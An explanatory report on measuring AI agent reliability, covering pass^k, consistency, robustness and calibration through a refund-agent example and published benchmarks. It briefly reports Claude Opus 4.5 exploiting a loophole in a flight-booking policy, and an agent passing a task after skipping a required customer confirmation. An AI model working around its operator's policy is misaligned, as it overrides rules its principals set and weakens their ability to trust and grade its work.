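# AI agent reliability in one domain, and how far the results carry over to others

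## What a claim about an agent's reliability says

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, combined with software that lets it use tools and act over several steps. An agent can look up an order, issue a payment and choose its next action based on the payment system's reply, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. The software around the model is called the scaffold, and it consists of the model's standing instructions, tools, memory and the loop that keeps calling the model until the job ends. Some writers call it a "harness" instead, as in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A test of an agent always tests the model and the scaffold together.

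Reliability is how dependably an agent performs under stated conditions. Anyone about to let an agent act unattended wants to know how reliable it is, but usually has to rely on scores from someone else's tasks.

Those scores mostly come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt, and a run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Two runs of the same task can end differently because a language model picks its words partly at random. Even with that randomness set to zero, outputs still vary for reasons such as how the provider batches requests on its servers, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of official evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. The success rate is the share of runs that pass.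 If an agent attempts 50 tasks four times each and passes 180 of the 200 runs, its success rate is 90%.

A domain is a family of tasks that share subject matter, tools and standards of success, such as software engineering or customer service. A workflow is one organisation's process within a domain, with its own cases, systems and rules. Two online shops both do customer service, but one may accept returns for 14 days and the other for 60, and their order systems may have nothing in common. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) builds on this difference in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for organisations that need to design assessments around their own goals.

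### The refund agent

Suppose a shop gives an agent the 1,000 refund requests it receives each month. About 700 are plain returns, and another 200 concern damaged or wrong items. The last 100 are for purchases paid partly with a gift card and partly with a bank card, so the money has to go back in the same proportions.

The agent has tools to check a customer's identity, read an order, issue a refund, send a confirmation and pass the case to staff. The shop requires the agent to check identity before it opens an order. The agent may refund an item only once, within 30 days of delivery, to the original payment method. Anything above $200 goes to staff.

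One real test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). It has a database of orders, tools for reading and changing it, a written policy, and a language model playing the customer. A run passes if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. *τ-bench* uses "domain" more narrowly than this report does, counting retail and airline service as two domains.

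Some of the refund agent's errors will be harmless, such as sending a confirmation twice or filing a "wrong size" return under "changed mind". Others will cost money, such as refunding $180 to a stranger who guessed an order number or paying the same customer twice. A success rate on its own counts each of these errors as one failed run.

### Two agents that succeed on 90% of cases

Suppose the shop tries two agents, and each settles 900 of the 1,000 requests correctly. One, the fixed-failure agent, gets every split payment wrong and everything else right. The other, the random-failure agent, has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request, whatever its kind.

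With the fixed-failure agent, the manager needs one rule, which is to send a request to staff if the order shows two means of payment. Staff then handle 100 requests, the agent handles 900, and all 900 come out right. No rule of this sort helps with the random-failure agent. Whatever the criterion, sending 100 requests to staff removes about 10 of the failures and leaves about 90 among the 900 requests that the agent still handles. To catch those, staff would have to check all 900.

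If both agents run the same 1,000 requests again, the fixed-failure agent fails on the same 100. The random-failure agent again fails on about 100, but only about 10 of them are requests it also failed the first time.

This is how capability and reliability can differ. Capability is what an agent can achieve, usually reported as its average success rate, and here it is equal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same contrast to argue for measuring reliability separately, and divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures.

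The argument depends on the bad tenth being recognisable, meaning that someone can identify those requests before the agent acts. An agent might fail on the same 100 requests every time even though they have no visible feature in common. Engineers could still study those failures because they recur, but the manager couldn't write a rule for them. Consistency is also not a virtue by itself, since an agent that fails on everything is perfectly consistent.

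Real systems fall somewhere between these two agents, and a little algebra says where. Let $p$ be the chance of success on a given task and $\bar p$ its average over all tasks. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{average of } p(1-p) + \text{variance of } p \text{ between tasks}$$

For both agents the left side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The fixed-failure agent has a $p$ of either 1 or 0 on every task, so the within-task part is zero and all 0.09 lies between tasks. The random-failure agent has a $p$ of 0.9 on every task, so all 0.09 lies within tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes a similar split with a more elaborate statistical model. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two question sets, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid.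 The models were more consistent on any single question in the table set than in the logic set, but varied more from one question to the next. They answered questions without the tools and steps of an agent's job, but their results show that equal averages can come from different mixtures of failure in real data.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that all this stops mattering only at perfect accuracy, since an agent that never fails is trivially consistent. Agents have not reached that point on realistic tasks. *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the same study, suggests 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for agents acting alone where the stakes are high, though this range is a judgement with no measurement behind it. For the refund shop, 99.9% means one mishandled request a month, and the $200 limit caps what most such errors can cost, provided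 the agent obeys it. The shop could probably tolerate that even if the errors were random, but a hospital pharmacy could not.

### The parts of a complete claim

The international standard that NIST uses defines reliability as an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". To apply this definition, someone has to specify the required performance, what counts as failure, the time interval and the conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet do so for agents in general. An agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route, so "failure" is ambiguous. An agent that browses the web may encounter almost anything, so nobody can write its operational profile, the engineering term for a list of the cases a system will face and how often each occurs. The software and data around the agent also keep changing.

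A single workflow is much easier. The shop knows what a wrong refund is, and it can count last month's requests by type. A complete claim about its agent might read:

> A named version of a named model, running in the shop's scaffold as of 1 September, settles 90% of requests in a single run, with a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 92%. This figure is for requests in the shop's usual proportions (70% plain returns, 20% damaged or wrong items, 10% split payments), with all systems working and customers writing in English. A request counts as settled if the order record ends up right and the agent kept every shop rule.

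The interval comes from 1,000 different requests, each run once. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000}$, or about 0.95 percentage points, and the interval extends about two standard errors each way. If any part of the claim changes, the test no longer supports the 90% figure.

A claim such as "this model is 90% reliable" can't be checked unless it also specifies how the model was served and which scaffold it ran in. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because they limit how much text it can take in or store its parameters at lower precision. The network therefore tells evaluators to record the provider and settings along with the model version. Anthropic reports that the scaffold's design has a substantial effect on long coding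 jobs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their benchmarks with a single scaffold and caution that another could produce a qualitatively different reliability profile.

The mix of cases matters just as much, and it affects the two 90% agents differently. After Christmas many customers spend gift cards, so split payments might rise from 10% to 20% of requests. With no change to either agent, the fixed-failure agent's success rate would drop to 80%, while the random-failure agent's would stay at 90%.

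Conditions are easy to leave out of a reliability claim because they seem like background. A tester's simulated customer may give the order number in the first line, while a real one may send a photograph and a long, angry message. For customer-facing uses, the International Network advises testing with prompts, interaction styles and task difficulty similar to those in real use. Another condition is whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers from the reliability study, argues that 90% accuracy may be good enough with a human reviewer but inadequate without one.

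An agent's score also depends on how success is judged, which can make the score too high or too low. An agent's closing message may announce a refund that never reached the database, so scoring only the message can overstate success. Checking the database is better but can still miss policy violations. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass one of their tasks after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires. Scoring can also be too strict. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from a successor to τ-bench on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and got a better result for the user, but the run was scored as a failure. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them, and accuracy on the remaining 26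 was significantly higher.

A shop that measures an agent's success rate is choosing what counts as success, even if it doesn't notice. Anthropic's example test for a refund agent checks whether the refund went through, whether the agent verified identity and stayed under a payment limit, and whether it showed empathy. Without the empathy requirement, the same transcripts might have a higher success rate.

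The rate also needs a unit, because success in a single run differs from success in all k runs at the same task, which testers write as pass^k.

The last part of the claim is its uncertainty, which depends on what the number describes. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because the test contains only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The shop always needs the generalized figure because next month's requests will be new. Even that figure's interval covers only requests like those in the test, so it wouldn't account for collection fees and partial deliveries if the shop started selling furniture.

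### Level, ranking and failure pattern

Transfer is the extent to which a result measured on one set of tasks holds on another. "The result" can mean any of three things, and people often don't say which one they mean.

The level is the agent's success rate. A manager needs it to decide whether to use an agent at all and how many staff to keep. The ranking orders several agents from most to least reliable, which is enough for choosing between them. The failure pattern is the kind of case an agent gets wrong, and a manager can use it to decide which requests to send to staff.

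In the invented figures below, two agents take a refund test and then three tests on other work. On each of the other tests, exactly one of the three carries over.

| Test | Agent P: success, typical failure | Agent Q: success, typical failure | What carries over from refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 91%, splits a sum wrongly | 89%, misses a deadline | (starting point) |
| Hotel bookings | 89%, books the wrong room type | 91%, overlooks a special request | Level, within two points |
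| Stock records | 62%, stops halfway | 48%, edits the wrong entry | Ranking |
| Expense claims | 55%, splits a sum wrongly | 70%, misses a deadline | Failure pattern |

In the hotel row, the level can hold while the ranking fails only because P and Q start so close together. If every agent's success rate carried over exactly, the ranking would too. The level can therefore hold without the ranking only when the gaps between agents are smaller than the error one is willing to ignore. This is common among leading agents, whose scores are often close. The ranking can also hold without the level, since every agent can get much worse while their order stays the same.

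In one early real case, a model's level did not carry over between two kinds of customer service that most people would group together. In 2024 Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, on both halves of τ-bench with the same method of calling tools. It succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks and about 35% of the airline tasks, a gap of 26 points. Newer models have long since passed those scores.

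Finding out whether agents rank in the same order on two sets of tasks requires testing several agents on both sets, so a pair of scores for one model is not enough. Comparing failure patterns takes even more work, because someone has to read the failed runs from both sets and sort them by cause, which a published success rate doesn't show.

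## Consistency over repeated runs of the same task

The fixed-failure agent and the random-failure agent both settle 90% of requests, so a test has to run each request several times to distinguish them. Testers report the results with two figures, both averaged over the tasks in the test: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k runs succeed. Both equal the ordinary success rate when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k tends to rise and pass^k tends to fall.

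The right figure to use depends on what happens when a run fails. A programmer with automatic tests can let an agent try ten times and keep a version that passes, so pass@10 is appropriate. The refund shop gets only one try, because the money for a wrong refund leaves its account at once. Yao and colleagues drew this contrast in 2024, when they introduced pass^k along with τ-bench. Pass^k covers only outcomes, whereas Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether repeated runs take similar steps and cost similar amounts.

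### Estimating the two figures

Suppose a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick k of the n runs. Of those picks, $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only successes and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures. The estimates for that task are therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

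and the tester averages each of them over all tasks. With eight runs, six successes and k = 3, pass^3 comes to 20/56, or 36%. pass@3 comes to 100%, since any three of the eight runs must include a success.

The formulas above avoid bias and require only that n be at least k. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, any particular set of k runs has probability $p^k$ of all succeeding, and the pass^k formula averages over every such set. Cubing the observed success rate of 75% instead gives 42%, but this shortcut overstates pass^k on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the cube by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. The matching shortcut for pass@k gives results that are too low, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed in setting out the estimator.

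### Equal means, different spreads

The three hypothetical agents below each succeed on 80% of runs overall. The even agent has an 80% chance on every task. The split agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. The mixed agent always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 60% chance on the other half.

| Agent | Mean | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
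| Even | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% | over 99.9% |
| Mixed | 80% | 68% | 56% | 51% | over 99.9% |
| Split | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An agent's mean success rate $\bar p$ only sets limits on pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all k runs of a task, averaged over tasks. Pass^k is lowest, at $\bar p^k$, when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task, and highest, at $\bar p$, when it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest. Where an agent falls between those limits depends on how much its success rate varies from task to task, which a tester has to measure.

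For k = 2 the relation is exact:

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}2 = \bar p^2 + \text{variance of } p \text{ between tasks}$$

The variance on the right is the between-task part of the split in the previous section. It is 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16 for the split agent, which is the full $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and zero for the even agent. Two runs per task are therefore enough for a first estimate of the spread. Dividing the between-task variance by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ gives the intraclass correlation, which ranges from 0 (even) to 1 (split).

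### Where real agents fall

The first pass^k results came from τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. In every run of a task, Yao and colleagues gave the simulated customer the same instructions and started from the same database, so only the conversation varied. They set the agent's randomness to zero but left the customer's on. GPT-4o's success rate was about 61%, but its pass^8 was below 25%. *J-tau* (2026), a similar Japanese benchmark, reports that τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a fixed right answer. Agents fail an unsolvable task in every run, which looks like perfectly consistent failure, and a steady agent can look erratic if the right answer shifts between runs.

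Newer models show the same drop. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports pass^k for its own model on the retail part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three openly available models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair reported faults in real software and automatic tests check the repair. They ran each model ten times per task with each combination of two scaffolds and two randomness settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models handle 73 emergencies in a simulated cockpit, three times each. The table's fourth column is the mean raised to the power k, which is what pass^k would be if every task were equally hard for the agent.

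| Agent and test | Mean | k | pass^k if all tasks were equally hard | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail (2024) | 61.2% | 8 | 2% | below 25% |
| LOGIGEN-32B, τ²-bench retail | 81.6% | 4 | 44% | 56.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 10% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.7-max, AeroCopilotBench | 58.9% | 3 | 20% | 50.7% |
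| Gemini 3.5 Flash, AeroCopilotBench | 59.4% | 3 | 21% | 42.5% |

The last two rows show a case like that of the invented agents, but with real ones. Qwen and Gemini succeeded on nearly the same number of runs, 129 and 130 out of 219, but Qwen handled 37 of the 73 emergencies correctly all three times, while Gemini did so for only 31. More of Gemini's successes came on emergencies that it got wrong in at least one other run.

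Several other results indicate how much of the variation lies between tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and was inconsistent on the other 35. About two thirds of the variance was between tasks and a third within them. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, the intraclass correlation was 0.66 for a DeepSeek model and 0.69 for a Gemini model. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents operate the parts of a computer interface, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, even though the result changed on 17.3% of the tasks. If an agent passes a task with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so half of 17.3% estimates the within-task variance, which is again about a third of the total. A similar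 calculation for the 12 cockpit models gives a within-task share of about half.

On this evidence, agents are often closer to the split agent than to the even one, which is more convenient for a manager. This is partly because benchmark designers choose tasks across a wide range of difficulty, and a test with many hopeless tasks will show a large between-task share whichever agent takes it. The share could be much smaller in a workflow of similar, fairly easy cases.

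Agents can also rank differently by pass^k than by mean score. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on tasks with deliberately unclear or incomplete instructions. DeepSeek's V4 Flash had the highest mean, 24.8% against 23.7% for GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.3 was ahead on pass^3, 12.3% to 11.0%. Among the scaffolds, Codex had a higher mean than NullClaw (22.2% to 19.9%) but a lower pass^3 (9.7% to 12.1%). A buyer who needs the same job done correctly every time would choose differently from one who can retry, although the gaps between the two models are small.

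All these figures come from repeating one identical task, but a shop rarely receives exactly the same request twice. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) defines pass^k over different instances of one type of task, such as ten separate incidents of the same kind in a company's service software. This is a harder standard because the agent has to handle differences between instances as well as its own variability. For agents that worked through a fixed set of tools, pass^10 was zero with all four underlying models, meaning they never got all ten instances of any task type right, though they got at least one right for 33% to 55% of types. The refund manager probably wants this version of pass^k, calculated separately for plain returns, damaged items and split payments.

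### Three causes of inconsistency in computer use

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) investigates why an agent that has completed a task once fails at it the next time. The agents operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The benchmark, OSWorld, has 361 tasks in office programs, web browsers and system settings, and a script checks the result of each. In ten runs per task, an agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% in all ten.

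The researchers changed one suspected cause at a time and compared three runs of each task before the change with three runs after it. They used two tests that compare results task by task, because pass^3 would stay the same if 40 tasks started passing all three runs while 40 others stopped doing so.

McNemar's test counts the tasks that switch between passing all three runs and not doing so. If a change has no real effect, gains and losses should be about equal, so the test computes

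$$\chi^2 = \frac{(\text{gains} - \text{losses})^2}{\text{gains} + \text{losses}}$$

With 60 gains and 40 losses, the statistic is 4.0, just above 3.84, the value that chance alone would exceed one time in twenty. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes on each task, so it also counts a task that improves from one success in three runs to two. It ranks the changes by size and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls.

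Three smaller open models ran with random word choice switched off and the server's batching effects removed. OpenCUA gained a net 20 dependable tasks and UI-TARS-1.5 gained 19, but a Qwen model lost 20. No model became fully consistent. OpenCUA succeeded on 25.9% of runs but passed all three runs on only 18.0% of tasks. With these settings, a model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so the remaining differences between runs presumably began in the computer it was operating. Making each model reuse one written plan in every run undid the Qwen model's losses and otherwise changed little.

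*GUI-HARVEST* (2026) describes how runs of the same task come to differ on a desktop. A window loads slowly or an unrelated dialog box appears, and a click meant for one button has a different result. In one example, two runs were the same for four steps, diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite scores.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, dock position and time zone, none of which affects the task. With these changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dependably completed 20 fewer tasks. GPT-5 dependably completed 10 fewer, which could be chance, and the number for Kimi K2.5 hardly changed.

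Some instructions were ambiguous. "Make Times New Roman the default font" could refer to the open document or to all future documents, but the checking script accepted only the second reading. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite every instruction to state what the script would check. They corrected 25 of the rewrites by hand, 20 that made the task impossible and 5 that made it trivial. With the clearer wording, GPT-5 gained a net 48 dependable tasks and Claude a net 22. Kimi's net gain of 9 was not statistically significant on McNemar's test, but the Wilcoxon test showed a significant rise in its successes.

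Clearer wording would probably produce smaller gains than these in ordinary use, because the rewrites used information from the checking script and so also fixed faults in the benchmark. In one task, the instruction was to give five addresses, but the script accepted exactly three, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. Another rewrite gave the agent the URL of a page it would otherwise have had to find.

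A further experiment allowed up to five retries after a failure. In one version, the agent learned only that it had failed. In the other, a simulated user who knew the expected result explained what was wrong. The explanation raised Kimi's pass^3 from 49.6% to 63.4%, GPT-5's from 55.7% to 63.2% and Claude's from 66.8% to 70.6%. Both versions allowed retries, so the gains come from the explanation.

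Even with clear instructions, an agent may follow a different plan each time it attempts a task. Starting from the clarified tasks, the researchers had a language model compare an agent's successful and failed runs, write a plan for the next attempts, and refine it after another round. The table gives the mean success rate followed by pass^3.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
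| Original instructions | 57.6%, 45.4% | 70.2%, 61.2% | 50.8%, 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 68.1%, 57.6% | 73.1%, 67.3% | 55.5%, 38.2% |
| Clarified, with refined plan | 72.5%, 65.1% | 73.0%, 66.2% | 56.3%, 42.4% |

GPT-5 improved with each round. Kimi's gain was significant after the first round but not after the second, and Claude got worse before recovering most of the loss. Claude often solved tasks with code, and the researchers suspect this misled the judge that wrote the plans, since the judge worked from visible changes on the screen. The method also relied on knowing for certain which earlier runs had succeeded and on reusing each plan for the same task, advantages that a shop handling new requests would not have.

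The mean rose along with pass^3, so some of the improvement is in capability. Dividing pass^3 by the mean partly separates capability from consistency, because it gives the chance that a successful run would be followed by two more successes on the same task. For GPT-5, this chance is 79% with the original instructions, 85% with clarified ones and 90% with the refined plan. For Kimi, the figures are 70%, 69% and 75%. Clearer instructions made Kimi succeed more often, but only the refined plan made its successes more repeatable.

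### Which causes move with the agent

Applying a consistency figure to another domain requires knowing which causes of variation between runs come from the agent and which come from the test environment.

In the cockpit test, the simulator always responds identically to the same sequence of actions, and the instructions don't change between runs, so any difference in results must come from the model or the system serving it. Even so, 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (30.6%) had both successes and failures. Yuan and colleagues found that for 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps omitted from failed runs were ones the same model carried out in another run of the same task.

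Small differences early in a run can also lead to large differences later. Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. An agent's overall score on SWE-bench Verified could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which of its ten runs was counted. A model would show this kind of variability in a new domain too, but the effect would depend on how much a mistake matters in the tasks there. For example, skipping a check on a return may cost $180 if the return is fraudulent, but does no harm if it is ordinary.

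Whoever writes the task controls its wording. In AM-Bench, agents succeeded on 76.5% of runs with full instructions and on 12.5% when the goal was missing. When the instructions left out a restriction, agents still completed the work in 77.5% of runs, but they broke the unstated rule every time, so none of those runs counted as a success. Unclear instructions can therefore produce consistent failures. If the shop forgot to tell its agent about the $200 limit, the agent might pay out $250 every time. Repeated runs would then show no variation, and only a check against the rule would reveal the problem.

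Consistency also depends on the environment in which the agent works. A refund agent that calls well-defined tools rarely encounters slow windows or stray dialog boxes. If the shop later had the same agent click through an old stock program, these would become a new source of inconsistency, even though the model had not changed.

A pass^k figure combines all of this, and there is little reason to expect it to hold in another domain. Even if the mean success rate stayed at 80%, pass^8 could be anywhere from 17% to 80%, depending on how difficulty is spread over the new tasks. The ranking of agents by consistency is only slightly more likely to carry over. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) groups its analytical tasks by the correct decision, such as going ahead or stopping. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on the "go" tasks than on the "stop" tasks, and the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 5, so which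 of two agents is more consistent can depend on the kind of decision even within one benchmark. On a third group, where the correct decision was to divert, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

Some models are more consistent than others on the same tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the share of 50 tasks whose results varied between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. But in an earlier set of Sonnet runs with the same configuration, the share was 25.3% on the 87 tasks from which those 50 came. Because the measured share varied this much for one model, a difference between two agents in one domain is weak evidence of a difference in another.

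The shop can at least find out the cause by replaying a failed request several times against a frozen copy of its order system, with the customer's messages fixed. Any variation that remains comes from the agent. If the variation disappears, the shop should look at its own systems and at how its customers phrase their requests.

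## Changed conditions, confidence and the severity of failures

Replaying the same request under fixed conditions shows how much an agent's behavior varies. In daily use, conditions also change. The payment system sometimes times out, customers word the same request in many ways, and a software update may rename half the fields in the order record. The manager would also like the agent to notice when it has probably made a mistake, and its mistakes to do little harm. Rabanser and colleagues measured all of this on the same agents in the study they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

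The four dimensions come from safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes, and are divided into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task agree on success or failure |
| | Action mix | Whether successful runs use the same kinds of action |
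| | Action order | Whether successful runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of the normal success rate kept when tools fail |
| | Formats | The same, when data and tools change their format |
| | Paraphrases | The same, when the instructions change their wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
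| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The study covers 15 agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent attempted every task five times, with random word choice switched off where the model allowed it. One benchmark was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after the flawed ones were removed. The other was GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general assistants. A GAIA question may require browsing the web, running code or reading an attached spreadsheet. Each has one short answer that the agent must match exactly. People get over 90% of the questions right.

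### The corrected formula for outcome consistency

Outcome consistency should be 1 when all runs of a task agree and 0 when half succeed and half fail. In their February 2026 preprint, Rabanser and colleagues calculated it for each task from $K$ runs with results $y_k$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) and an observed success rate $\hat p$:

$$C = 1-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (y_k-\hat p)^2$$

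Suppose three of five runs succeed, so $\hat p$ is 0.6. The squared differences add up to 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.2, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.30. The denominator, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, is 0.24, so the ratio is 1.25 and $C$ is −0.25. Four successes give the same ratio, 0.20/0.16 = 1.25. The squared differences always add up to $K\hat p(1-\hat p)$, so the success rate cancels and the ratio is $K/(K-1)$.

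The team then replaced negative values with 0, according to *Methodology* from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project for testing agents. Every task with mixed results therefore scored 0, whether the agent had succeeded once or four times, so the metric became the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result.

Four readers reported the mistake. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the live dashboard for the study, gives the replacement, $(2\hat p-1)^2$.

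| Successes in five runs | February formula, after clipping | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

If only the factor $K/(K-1)$ had been removed, every mixed task would still have scored exactly 0, even without clipping. The new formula also changes the denominator to 1/4, the largest variance a pass-or-fail task can have. It expands to $1-4\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is 1 minus four times the within-task variance from the comparison of the two 90% refund agents. Over many runs, the fixed-failure agent would score 1 and the random-failure agent 0.64. With only five runs per task, the random-failure agent would average about 0.71, because the variance measured over a few runs is, on average, lower than the true variance. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

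Outcome consistency is only useful next to the success rate, because an agent that fails every time has a $\hat p$ of 0 and scores $(0-1)^2 = 1$. On Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, for example, the least accurate agent succeeded on 12.9% of runs but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, as high as any agent there.

The correction makes agents look steadier than they did in February. *New Paper*, the essay that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75% that month. The GAIA scores now range from 0.58 to 0.84, but the models tested and the GAIA test changed at the same time.

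The other consistency metrics measure how the agent worked. Suppose the refund agent checks identity, reads the order, refunds the item and sends a confirmation on one run, but reads the order before checking identity on another. Both runs contain the same four actions, so the action mix is perfectly consistent. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in four steps, so the consistency of the sequence is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The customer gets the same refund either way, but only one run follows the shop's rule.

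Resource consistency is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities divided by their mean, averaged over the types of resource. The GAIA scores of 0.54 to 0.77 correspond to typical variation of roughly 62% to 26% between runs of the same question, which makes it harder to set a budget.

### Faults, formats and paraphrases

A robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If the refund agent's success rate drops from 90% to 81% when tools fail, it scores 0.90. An agent that drops from 30% to 27% also scores 0.90, because the ratio is meant to leave out capability.

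For the fault test, the researchers made tool calls fail with probability 0.2. Three quarters of the faults were timeouts, server errors and refusals because of too many requests. The rest were lost connections and damaged or empty replies. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it passes the fault on to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment ran as the pseudocode describes, agents saw a fault on only about 2% of calls. Most agents scored close to 1 on this metric, perhaps partly because the test was mild.

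The format test changed how data looked without changing what it meant. In τ-bench, a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and replies came inside an extra layer of structure. Agents also handled these changes well. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they did not test larger changes, such as a reorganised database or a new version of a tool.

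For the paraphrase test, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of someone typing in a hurry, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. The rewrites were supposed to keep the full meaning, but at least one published example does not. The original task asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rewrite names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. Paraphrase scores therefore reflect some change in difficulty as well as wording.

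### Stated confidence

After each run, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had done the task correctly. They chose this method because any customer of a commercial model can use it, which is usually not true of methods that read a model's internal probabilities.

To calculate calibration, they sorted runs into ten bands by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the success rate there:

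$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b-\bar c_b\rvert$$

$n_b$ is the number of runs in band $b$, $N$ is the total number of runs, $\bar y_b$ is the band's success rate and $\bar c_b$ is its average confidence. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is 1 minus the average of $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence in a run and $y$ is its result.

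Suppose an agent handles ten refund requests and gets eight right. The table shows what three ways of stating confidence would earn.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every request | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 60% on the eight correct, 40% on the two wrong | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 100% on every request | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

An agent that reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the manager find the two bad refunds. The agent that reports 60% or 40% badly understates its success rate, but the manager can use its figures to identify both failures, which is what matters if staff are to review the doubtful cases. Both agents have the same Brier score, so the study's headline figure for predictability, which is based on that score alone, can't distinguish them.

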